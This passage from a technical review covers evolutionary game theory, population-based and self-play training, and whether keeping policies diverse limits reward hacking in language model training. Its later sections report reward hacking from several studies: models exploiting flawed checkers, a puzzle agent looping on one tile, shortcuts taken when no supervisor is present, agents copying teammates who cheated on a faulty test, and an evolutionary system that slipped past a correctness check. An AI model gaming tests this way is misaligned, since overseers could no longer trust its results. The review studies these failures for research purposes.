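where x_i is the probability of action i, f_i its payoff and f̄ the average payoff. The extra term pulls the policy towards a fixed mixture c at a rate M. In rock-paper-scissors, a pull towards the equal mixture turns the circles into inward spirals. In other games the resting point is only close to a Nash equilibrium, and the distance depends on M.

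Bauer and colleagues prove convergence for a class of games that includes all zero-sum games. The proof allows for random outcomes and steps of fixed size, in which case the policy keeps moving but repeatedly returns close to the resting point. They also simulated the rule, without language models, in small games with two or three players. Two established algorithms with weaker guarantees, WoLF-PHC and frequency-adjusted Q-learning, did worse as the games got larger.

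The rule has a close relative in language model training, however. If the rewards are fixed, setting the right-hand side to zero gives

x_i = M c_i / (M + f̄ − f_i).

This is the optimum under a forward KL penalty with weight M and reference policy c. When the reward is fixed, the penalty therefore acts like mutation in a population, keeping every answer present at a low level.

Neural replicator dynamics, which Hennes and others published in 2020, brings the plain replicator rule to neural networks. It drops the factor p_i from the softmax policy gradient, so each logit moves in proportion to its action's advantage. The paper includes both theory and training experiments, but the networks were small and played card games such as simplified poker. Without a mutation term, the underlying dynamics still circle in games like rock-paper-scissors, and only the policy's average over time approaches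 the equilibrium.

### Two models of training as a contest

*An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) is a short theoretical paper that applies replicator dynamics to RLHF, with no simulation or trained model. Two models compete for a human judge's preference, and each behaves in either an aligned or a misaligned way. If only one is aligned, the judge prefers it, with an error rate of ε. If both behave alike, the judge may still favour one of them. With a fair judge, alignment is always the better strategy and both models become aligned. Mattsson concludes that a strongly biased judge leads to a stable outcome in which the favoured model is aligned and the other is misaligned.

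The payoffs in the paper don't support the claim of stability. Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time and picks model B 95% of the time when both behave alike. The best responses then form a cycle:

1. If both are aligned, A wins 5% of the time. It would win 10% by being misaligned, because the judge sometimes errs.
2. If only B is aligned, B wins 90%. It would win 95% by being misaligned too.
3. If both are misaligned, A wins 5%. It would win 90% by being aligned.
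4. If only A is aligned, B wins 10%. It would win 95% by being aligned, which leads back to the first case.

Under replicator dynamics, the two models cycle around a point where A is aligned about 6% of the time and B about 94%. The average is close to Mattsson's conclusion, but neither model settles at a fixed rate. The claim of a stable outcome does hold if the bias appears only when both models are aligned.

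Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study why networks rely on misleading cues, or shortcuts. They trained ordinary image classifiers on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape was the feature that solved the task. Their theory treats each training image as a player that pushes the network towards colour or shape, with a payoff equal to how much the update reduces the error on that image. They prove that updates computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut in the long run, while updates from small random batches favour the correct feature. In the experiments, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour.

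Although an exploit is a kind of shortcut, I don't think the result supports using small batches to reduce reward hacking. The theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features, and it doesn't cover rewards or answers that the model samples itself. Smaller batches also increase drift in reinforcement learning.

### Training on agreement

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) comes closest in this line of work to real language models. It studies test-time reinforcement learning, which has no answer key and rewards answers that agree with the majority, the same signal that EVOL-RL starts from. Common answers earn more under this reward, so it depends on frequency in the harmful direction.

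In the simplest form of self-agreement reward, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample gives the same answer. A policy that always gives answer i earns 1 against itself, while any other policy t earns only t_i against it, where t_i < 1 is the probability that t gives answer i. Always giving the same answer is therefore evolutionarily stable, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the idealised dynamics, the model almost always converges to the answer that was most common at the start.

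Hwang and Hwang add a term of strength c that pulls the policy towards giving all n possible answers equally often. They prove that there are three regimes:

| Strength of the pull | Value for ten answers | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/n | Below 0.10 | Only policies dominated by one answer |
| Between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) | 0.10 to 0.28 | Both kinds, depending on the start |
| Above n/(4(n − 1)) | Above 0.28 | Only the equal mixture |

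In the middle regime, a weaker pull can prevent collapse if it is applied early. If one of ten answers has a probability of 20% and the other nine are equally likely, a pull of 0.18 is enough. At 30% it takes 0.23, and from 50% upward it takes the full 0.28.

They also analyse a bonus for rare answers, equal to −c log(the answer's share of the group). Near collapse, a typical informative group of G answers has one dissenter. The majority earns a reward of 1 and the dissenter earns 0, but the dissenter's bonus is larger by c log(G − 1). The dissenting answer therefore becomes more likely only if c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight. This threshold applies if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Adding it afterwards raises the threshold to 1.55 near collapse, because the division enlarges the majority's reward but not the bonus. A policy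 that is still varied needs a c of about 1.38.

Training results matched these predictions. Hwang and Hwang trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 128 MATH-500 problems, in groups of eight. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer. With a bonus of c = 0.6, at most 1.9% had collapsed when the bonus was added before the division, compared with 62–77% when it was added after. The measured threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after.

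| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority reward only | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| With the bonus (0.6, before the division) | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but lost nearly all the improvement in pass@1. When a reward model chose among 32 answers, the untrained model did best. The researchers chose the problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them, which makes the test harder than usual. They also prove, for the idealised dynamics, that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes which of two answers is more probable. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but making that answer the most probable requires another signal, such as a verifier.

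### Stability as a training target

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a language model with evolutionary stability as the objective. Hwang and Hwang use stability to predict the outcome of training on another objective. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and similar games, then analysed which kinds of program would spread in a population, but they didn't update the models' weights.

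*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) comes closer to evolutionary stability. It uses GRPO to train agents for strategic games and subtracts a penalty from the reward for being exploitable, which it estimates by playing the agent against a few adversarial strategies. Resisting a chosen set of opponents is weaker than evolutionary stability, which requires a comparison with every alternative. The method also gives the same penalty to all attempts against the same training opponent, so if those attempts form one GRPO group, the penalty cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

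A more direct approach would be to copy the current model, train the copy to score as well as possible against the original, and check whether it scores higher than the original does against itself. If it does, the original isn't stable, but if it doesn't, a better challenger might still exist. This procedure makes sense only where a model's payoff depends on other models or other answers, because with an ordinary reward it would just be a roundabout way of maximising reward. Even then, the stable policy may be one nobody wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

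## Training against a population of opponents

Rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy because its moves beat one another in a cycle. The same kind of cycle can make self-play fail, in which an agent trains against its own latest version. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about an agent for the video game StarCraft II, uses the game to illustrate the problem. An agent that prefers rock learns to play paper, because paper beats rock. Training against paper then teaches it scissors. Training against scissors brings it back to rock, so the fourth version is the same as the first even though each version beats the one before.

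Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain which games cause this. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's payoff against agent w. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a transitive game, the agent with the higher rating wins, so an agent that beats the latest version also beats every earlier version that the latest one could beat. In a cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part it can keep returning to similar strategies without improving overall.

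### Keeping the old opponents

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all the previous ones. Suppose the first policy plays rock, and a tie between two best responses goes to the move that wasn't just played. The next policies play paper twice, then scissors, rock, paper and scissors three times each. After 15 policies, the pool contains four rocks, five papers and six scissors. Rock is the best reply to a random member of this pool, but it gains an average of only 1/15 of a point per game. The best reply to the latest policy alone gains a full point. New policies keep cycling through the three moves, but the mixture becomes harder to beat.

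The drawback is that a weak early policy gets as much weight as a strong recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the method to allow any weights. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Give each player a pool containing one policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies in the pools against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
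3. Use the table to compute a mixture over each pool.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

Equal weights in step 3 give fictitious play. Weights from the Nash equilibrium of the table give double oracle, an older algorithm that solves rock-paper-scissors in three policies. If the pool starts with rock, the best response is paper. With only rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is an equal mixture, and no new policy can beat it.

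Lanctot and colleagues also give every policy in the pool a minimum probability, so that new policies don't adapt too closely to one equilibrium. One of their methods for computing the mixture adds this minimum to replicator dynamics, where it has much the same purpose as a mutation term.

One way to test whether agents adapt too closely to their training partners is to train several pairs separately and then swap partners between pairs. In a laser tag game, agents trained by ordinary independent learning lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their reward on three maps after the swap. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO lost 5.5%, 8% and 15%.

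The benefit disappeared in two games where the agents didn't need to respond to each other. Swapping partners in those games reduced the reward of independently trained agents by no more than about 2%. With unfamiliar partners, the population method earned 6% less reward than independent learning in one game and 14% less in the other.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II players in 2019, is the best-known system of this kind. StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, and some take longer to learn than others. According to DeepMind, ordinary reinforcement learning would concentrate on the strategies easiest to improve. In this form of premature convergence, the other strategies would then look weaker because the agent had stopped practising them.

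Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a league with three types of agent:

- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against past members of the league, most often those that beat them.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
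- **League exploiters** played against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members shared.

The program periodically reset the exploiters to the starting policy, which had learned from human games. An exploiter could therefore specialise in one surprising strategy without having to defend against everything else. The league trained 12 agents, saved almost 900 players over 44 days, and produced main agents that ranked above 99.8% of human players.

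To see what each part contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues on one map with one of the game's three races. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents and separately scored how hard each whole league was to exploit:

| League | Rating of main agents | Score of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
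| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 rating points corresponds to winning about 84% of games, so the exploiters helped a lot. A second comparison used only main agents and changed how they chose opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
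|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that lost the ability to beat some of its predecessors. Fictitious play prevented much of this forgetting but learned slowly. A mixture of the two produced a strong agent with much less forgetting.

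Human data mattered even more than the league. AlphaStar's rating was 149 without it, 1,020 when training started from a policy learned from human games, and 1,400 when training also penalized moving away from that policy. The penalty added 380 points, more than both kinds of exploiter together. Much of AlphaStar's variety came from human games and survived because training kept the policy close to the one learned from them.

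### Diversity measured by results

Two strategies can look very different and still win and lose against the same opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measure diversity using the payoff table. Let A_ij be agent i's payoff against agent j, and let p be the table's Nash equilibrium, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. The diversity of the pool is

d = Σ p_i p_j max(A_ij, 0), summed over all pairs.

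It counts how much the agents in the equilibrium beat one another. For rock, paper and scissors, each has a probability of 1/3, and three of the nine ordered pairs are wins worth 1, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. Changing the pool gives:

| Pool | Equilibrium | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and paper | Always paper | 0 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | One third each | 0.33 |
| The same, with a second kind of scissors | One third rock, one third paper, one third scissors of either kind | 0.33 |
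| The same three, with a move that loses to all of them | One third each of the original moves | 0.33 |
| The same three, with a move that beats all of them | Always the new move | 0 |

When diversity is measured by which opponents a strategy beats, a second scissors strategy in rock-paper-scissors adds none, however different its tactics look. A strategy that only loses in a new way also adds none. This measure avoids the main weakness of diversity rewards based on wording, because a reworded strategy with the same results earns no credit.

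But the measure depends on which opponents are already in the pool. In a pool of only rock and paper, rock seems worthless. A program that deleted rock for that reason would have to rediscover it once scissors appeared.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the measure as a training objective by having each agent in the equilibrium practise against the opponents it already beats or ties with. Practising against the opponents it loses to would make the strategies more alike, because training rock against paper, for example, makes it more like scissors. They tested their method on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. The method produced populations that beat those from fictitious play, responses to the equilibrium, and self-play. Part of the advantage over self-play came from keeping a population. When self-play also kept all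 its past agents, it slightly outperformed fictitious play and responses to the equilibrium.

Later work defines diversity in several other ways. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) proves that adding a policy trained with its diversity-aware objective strictly enlarges the range of payoffs that mixtures of the pool can produce. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that researchers don't define diversity consistently, and its own definition combines differences in behaviour with differences in payoff.

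### A language model playing both sides

Language models can take part in these games directly. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) adapts PSRO so that language models generate the policies. In safety training, one model can act as the opponent by searching for prompts that draw unsafe answers from another.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model in both roles with a method called Self-RedTeam. They compared it with training only the attacker against a fixed defender, and had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known types of strategy:

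| Training | Share of the most common strategy | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 86.3% | 1.9 |
| Both sides | Below 30% | 4.6 |

The effective number gives little weight to strategies that the attacker rarely used. The difference probably arises because a defender that is also learning gets the most practice against common strategies, which lowers the attacker's reward for using them. This makes the attacker's reward frequency-dependent without anyone having to define a distance between answers.

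But an opponent alone wasn't enough to keep the attacks diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that each side wrote before its turn, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all.

The Self-RedTeam paper also proves that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe according to the reward model. Refusing always scores zero, so a defender that scored below zero could do better by refusing. But Self-RedTeam trains the current model against itself, without a pool of earlier versions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

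### Tasks without an opponent

Most language model training has a fixed task and no opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues treat this as a transitive game in which an agent's rating is its ordinary reward. The choice of opponent then makes no difference, because subtracting the opponent's rating doesn't change which policy is best. Strategies in such a game can't beat one another in a cycle, so a population of opponents isn't needed to prevent cycling.

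Their diversity measure is also zero in this case. If one answer has the highest reward, the equilibrium always uses it. If two correct answers earn the same reward, neither beats the other. Payoff-based diversity therefore gives no reason to keep a second correct method for a single problem.

The approach becomes useful again if problems take the place of opponents. If one method solves geometry problems and another solves algebra problems, their results differ and a model needs both, whereas two wordings of the same method would have identical results. AlphaStar's test for forgetting also applies. A developer can keep old problems and check the model's worst result on them, as well as its average on new ones.

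A fixed set of problems doesn't adapt to the model, so several groups have trained a second model, or the same model in a second role, to write new ones.

### Teachers and students in PopuLoRA

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, trained four teachers and four students on top of one seven-billion-parameter coding model. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights don't change, so eight of them need much less memory than eight full models. Training repeats these steps:

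1. Pair each teacher with a student, favouring pairs whose past results suggest an even match.
2. Have the teacher write problems about short Python programs, such as finding the input that produces a given output.
3. Have the student try each problem eight times, and run the code to check its answers.
4. Reward the student for correct answers, and the teacher for the share of attempts that fail. A problem that nobody solves earns the teacher nothing, and an invalid one earns −1.
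5. Every ten updates, replace the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the best adapters.

The baseline, a single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems, soon solved nearly all of them because they had become easy. By step 100, one problem was a program that multiplied a number by three. The teachers in the population wrote longer and more complex programs as training went on, and the students' success rates rose and fell as each side caught up with the other.

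The models' average accuracy on ten tests was:

| Training | Three coding tests | Seven mathematics tests | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| One adapter in both roles | 54.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| One teacher, one student (student's score) | 57.1% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Four teachers, four students (students' average) | 58.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

(The abstract reports that the population beat the baseline on all ten tests, but the detailed scores put it behind on AIME 2024 and GSM8K.)

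Nearly all the overall gain came from separating the two roles. The single student did as well on average as the students in the larger population, and better on seven of the ten tests, with a quarter as many adapters to train. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to this separation. The larger population scored much higher on LiveCodeBench (27.4% compared with 17.3%), so it may help on some tasks. A run with eight teachers and eight students scored only 42.5%, but that was after half as many updates.

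The population's problems also covered a growing range of program structures. This is weaker evidence of diversity than it sounds, because the measure uses features such as length, nesting and the number of variables, and a teacher could increase all of these by making one kind of problem longer.

### How a task-setter can win without teaching

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse this weakness. In their method, one 32-billion-parameter model alternates between putting bugs into real software and repairing them. If the solver fixes a share s of its attempts, a valid bug earns the task-setter 1 − 1.8s, except that it earns −0.8 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. For a bug that the solver fixes with probability p, the average reward over eight attempts is

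1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸].

This is highest when p is about 26%. PopuLoRA's teacher reward has its maximum at the same point.

The task-setter therefore gets the most reward by keeping the solver at that success rate, whether or not the solver learns anything. If the task-setter had enough control over the tests, it could write one that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does.

Requiring honest tests doesn't remove the problem. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" strategy in which the task-setter finds one kind of difficulty that it can increase forever, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. It could also chain easy problems together. If the solver gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves a four-step chain 24% of the time. Once the solver reaches 90% per step, the task-setter can bring the success rate back to 25% by lengthening the chain to 13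 steps. The task-setter has converged on one kind of problem and still receives almost its maximum reward.

None of their experiments ended with either strategy, but they ran for only 150 updates. The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on bug reports and tests that people had written or selected.

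Competition between the roles seems to have contributed little to these gains. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the task-setter only for producing valid bugs, ignoring how often the solver fixed them, the results were almost as good. The instructions for creating bugs mattered more, since a simple request to introduce a bug led to trivial one-line changes, while asking the model to delete substantial code or undo past changes produced more useful bugs. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs also did worse than one that kept making new ones.

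In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, more self-play should bring an agent closer to unbeatable play. When self-play involves a task-setter, however, Wei and colleagues recommend stopping before the task-setter finds its best strategy. They also recommend basing the problems on large and varied collections of real code and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions.

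## Whether preserving diversity reduces reward hacking

A policy that has settled on an exploit has also lost most of its variety, so preserving diversity may give some protection against reward hacking. But it may also make the model explore more and find exploits it would otherwise have missed.

### The case for diversity

A varied policy uses any single exploit less often, which limits the damage before anyone notices. It also recovers more easily once developers correct the reward. Recovery can start at once if a third of the answers are still honest, but if only one in a million is, training may need thousands of updates just to sample one. Developers could also go back to an earlier checkpoint, so diversity mostly saves them from repeating training.

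Measuring diversity might also reveal an exploit, because the policy narrows when an exploit takes over, but it also narrows when training succeeds. The collapse detector of Tang and colleagues would miss an exploit because it ignores a fall in entropy while the reward is still rising, and the reward rises when one takes over. The size of the gradient may be a better signal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the gradient grew just as a small mathematics model began to fool its judge.

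GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, make a more general argument. A developer who isn't sure the reward is right shouldn't commit the model to one answer. Their objective draws a reward function R from a set of plausible ones, samples n answers, and scores the whole set by its best member:

J = E[max R(y_i)], averaged over reward functions and samples.

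If m reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different answer, the best policy gives each of those answers a probability of 1/m whenever n is at least 2. With only one reward function, always giving the highest-reward answer is optimal for any n.

This hedge helps against an exploit only in some cases. Suppose a developer thinks a suspicious kind of answer is worth 1.0 with probability w and is otherwise a worthless exploit, while honest answers are worth 0.6 either way. With n = 2, the objective is highest when the suspicious answer's share is 0.8w / (0.8w + 1.2(1 − w)). At w = 80%, that share is 73%, whereas maximising the average reward would raise it to 100%. At w = 50%, the suspicious answer is worth 0.5 on average, so maximising the average reward would eliminate it, but the hedged policy still gives it 40% of the time. Scoring a set by its best member makes sense only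 if someone can later tell which member was good.

### One exploit and three honest methods

Suppose now that nobody doubts the reward. An exploit pays 1.0 and three honest methods pay 0.6 each. Before training, the exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 answers and the honest methods share the rest equally. The optimum then depends on the training target:

| Target | Exploit's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
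| Reward alone | 100% |
| Standard KL penalty, β = 0.02 | over 99.9% |
| Standard KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 23% |
| Standard KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Proportional to reward | 36% |
| MARA, with a threshold of 0.5 | 25% |

Reward-proportional training limits the exploit to 1.0/2.8 of the answers, or about 36%. That is much better than 100%, but an agent that cheats on 36% of tasks has about a 99% chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks. The 36% is also 3,600 times the exploit's original share. Proportional training and MARA don't adjust for how rare an answer used to be, so they promote a rare exploit just as they promote a rare correct method.

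The stronger KL penalties do better here because they keep rare answers rare. They would suppress an excellent new method with a reward of 1.0 in the same way, because nothing in the formula distinguishes it from an exploit.

The 36% also depends on how the program counts answers. If it treats ten variants of the exploit as ten different outcomes, their combined share is 10/11.8, or 85%. And if the honest methods always fail, a reward-proportional policy uses only the exploit. *Kevin* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a small model was learning to write fast programs for graphics processors. When it couldn't write a correct program, copying the reference implementation was probably the only way to earn a reward. Switching to a stronger model helped, but that model found other shortcuts, so the developers added stricter checks that gave those shortcuts zero reward.

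### How exploration can make hacking worse

Some exploits stay harmless only because the model never samples them. In the earlier example of a 300-update run, a diversity method that makes unusual answers ten times as likely raises the chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit from 7% to 54%. The method also makes rare honest solutions easier to find, but if the exploit gets a higher reward, training will favour it once the model has found both.

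A diversity bonus gives the model something else to exploit. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on school mathematics learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look different. When the researchers reduced the bonus for text unrelated to the question, the model switched to random text that was superficially related. The problem didn't occur with a reward model that judged the whole response.

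Other methods restrict the bonus. *CDE* (2025) caps it at a fraction of the ordinary reward, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives it only for correct answers, because a model can vary its answers more easily than it can get them right. These limits stop the model from sacrificing correctness for variety, but they don't protect against exploits of the checker itself, because the checker would count an exploit as a correct answer and the model would still receive the bonus.

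### Tests in language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) varied exploration directly. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid puzzles. Some of the puzzles have a visible reward, used for training, and a hidden score for the intended behaviour.

In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns the visible reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over one tile. At the two largest model sizes, they earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without this training averaged a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Completing laps therefore seems to earn about as much visible reward as the exploit, so this should be a favourable case for diversity to help.

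An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't change the outcome, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the models' output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that random variation between tokens differs from committing to another route. If a different route takes eight unusual moves in a row, and the model makes each with a probability of 10%, it will complete the route on average once in 100 million attempts.

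In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Prompts that told the model to consider unexplored areas made it explore more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it converged on it. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration too, but the shortcut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is absent, so a model that explored better would still converge on it.

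The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against small judges that scored answers without reasoning first. The models' scores from these judges rose while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance. Kirk and colleagues found that a heavier KL penalty can also reduce diversity, so the penalty is at best an indirect test of whether diversity reduces reward hacking.

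Ackermann and colleagues had more success penalizing the size of the gradient. They reason that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a slightly different answer would score much worse. Their method beat a KL penalty in RLHF and on mathematics, even though it doesn't try to keep the model's answers varied.

### GARDO and image models

The closest test of a diversity term comes from image generation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train an image model on narrow goals, such as GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects. Ordinary training produced high scores but noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

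GARDO combines a selective KL penalty with a diversity term. The penalty applies to about 10% of images, those that rank much higher under the training reward than under two other reward models. GARDO also regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. The diversity term multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. An image at a distance of 0.05 keeps 5% of its advantage, so an exploit that makes all the images look alike loses most of its reinforcement.

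The held-out quality score below comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that took no part in training:

| Training | GenEval | Held-out quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Selective KL penalty | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Selective KL penalty and diversity term | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

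(The run with an ordinary penalty also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which by itself raised held-out quality only to 6.91.)

The selective penalty recovered 1.88 of the 2.97 points of quality that GRPO had lost, and the diversity term added 0.66. When the goal was to render text correctly, the penalty added 1.11 points and the diversity term 0.53. The diversity term seems to help, but the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. He et al. tested the diversity term alone only on a toy problem, so its effect on real images without the penalty is unknown.

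These experiments also suggest that a model can lose a lot of diversity without the damage that He and colleagues associate with hacking. The model with the ordinary KL penalty had the highest held-out quality in the table but was less diverse than the full GARDO model, partly because it had learned less of the GenEval task. With a different training algorithm and an ordinary KL penalty, diversity fell from 21.84 to 13.87 while held-out quality rose from 9.70 to 11.51.

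*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that the diversity bonus can harm image models, since noisy or low-quality images may look very different from the rest and so earn it. GARDO partly avoids this by leaving negative advantages unchanged. But an unusual image that exploits the training reward has a positive advantage, and it keeps more of that advantage than a typical exploit would.

### Exploits in evolutionary search

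Evolutionary search has a long record of exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a program-repair system that was supposed to fix a sorting program but made it return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another case, a MAP-Elites search looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with each foot touching the ground for a given share of the time. The researchers expected it to find no way to walk without any foot contact, but it found a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. That solution was welcome, but a method that finds such unlikely behaviors will also find obscure flaws in a scoring program.

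Systems that use language models have the same problem. In 2025, Sakana AI acknowledged that its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for speeding up graphics-processor programs, had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

An archive may not preserve the solutions that do the task as intended. MAP-Elites keeps the highest scorer in each cell, so an exploit that gets the maximum score in any kind of program can spread from cell to cell. The archive would still look diverse because it would contain short programs, long programs and programs with different memory use, but they would all rely on the same exploit.

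Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists three risks: the search may raise one part of a combined score and ignore the rest, break a rule because the gain in score exceeds the penalty, or find inputs that make the evaluator return false high scores. The recommended defences are mostly checks on the programs and the evaluator, and none relies on making the search more diverse. The guide advises users to keep the scoring code hidden from the language model, run each program twice on the same input, test the winning programs on held-out data, and be suspicious of any program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably hard-coded the answer.

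### When agents copy one another

A group of agents provides less protection if one agent's exploit spreads to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

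In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All the models had fixed weights, so this imitation involved no training. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

Vaid also found that every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code. Measuring diversity by the text of the programs might therefore have shown plenty of variety among agents that were all cheating.

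Differences between models mattered more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%, so a team that mixed such a model with others might resist cheating better, but Vaid didn't test mixed teams.

### Varied training tasks

Varied tasks can protect against an exploit even if the policy itself becomes narrow. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every task, and a flawed checker accepts it on a share u of them. If the model's average reward is V, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V elsewhere. Its average advantage is

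u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

When the model succeeds half the time, training suppresses an exploit that works on 30% of tasks and reinforces one that works on 80%. Once the model succeeds 90% of the time, training suppresses both.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) derives a more general version of this rule and tests the idea on a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong if each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16% if all 64 shared the same one. The 16% figure varied widely between runs, but at a higher learning rate the shared error grew in all ten runs.

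The protection came from the weights the problems shared. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems accepting an error no longer mattered. A strong KL penalty also removed the benefit. The hacking rate stayed at the starting model's level when training would otherwise have reduced it, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

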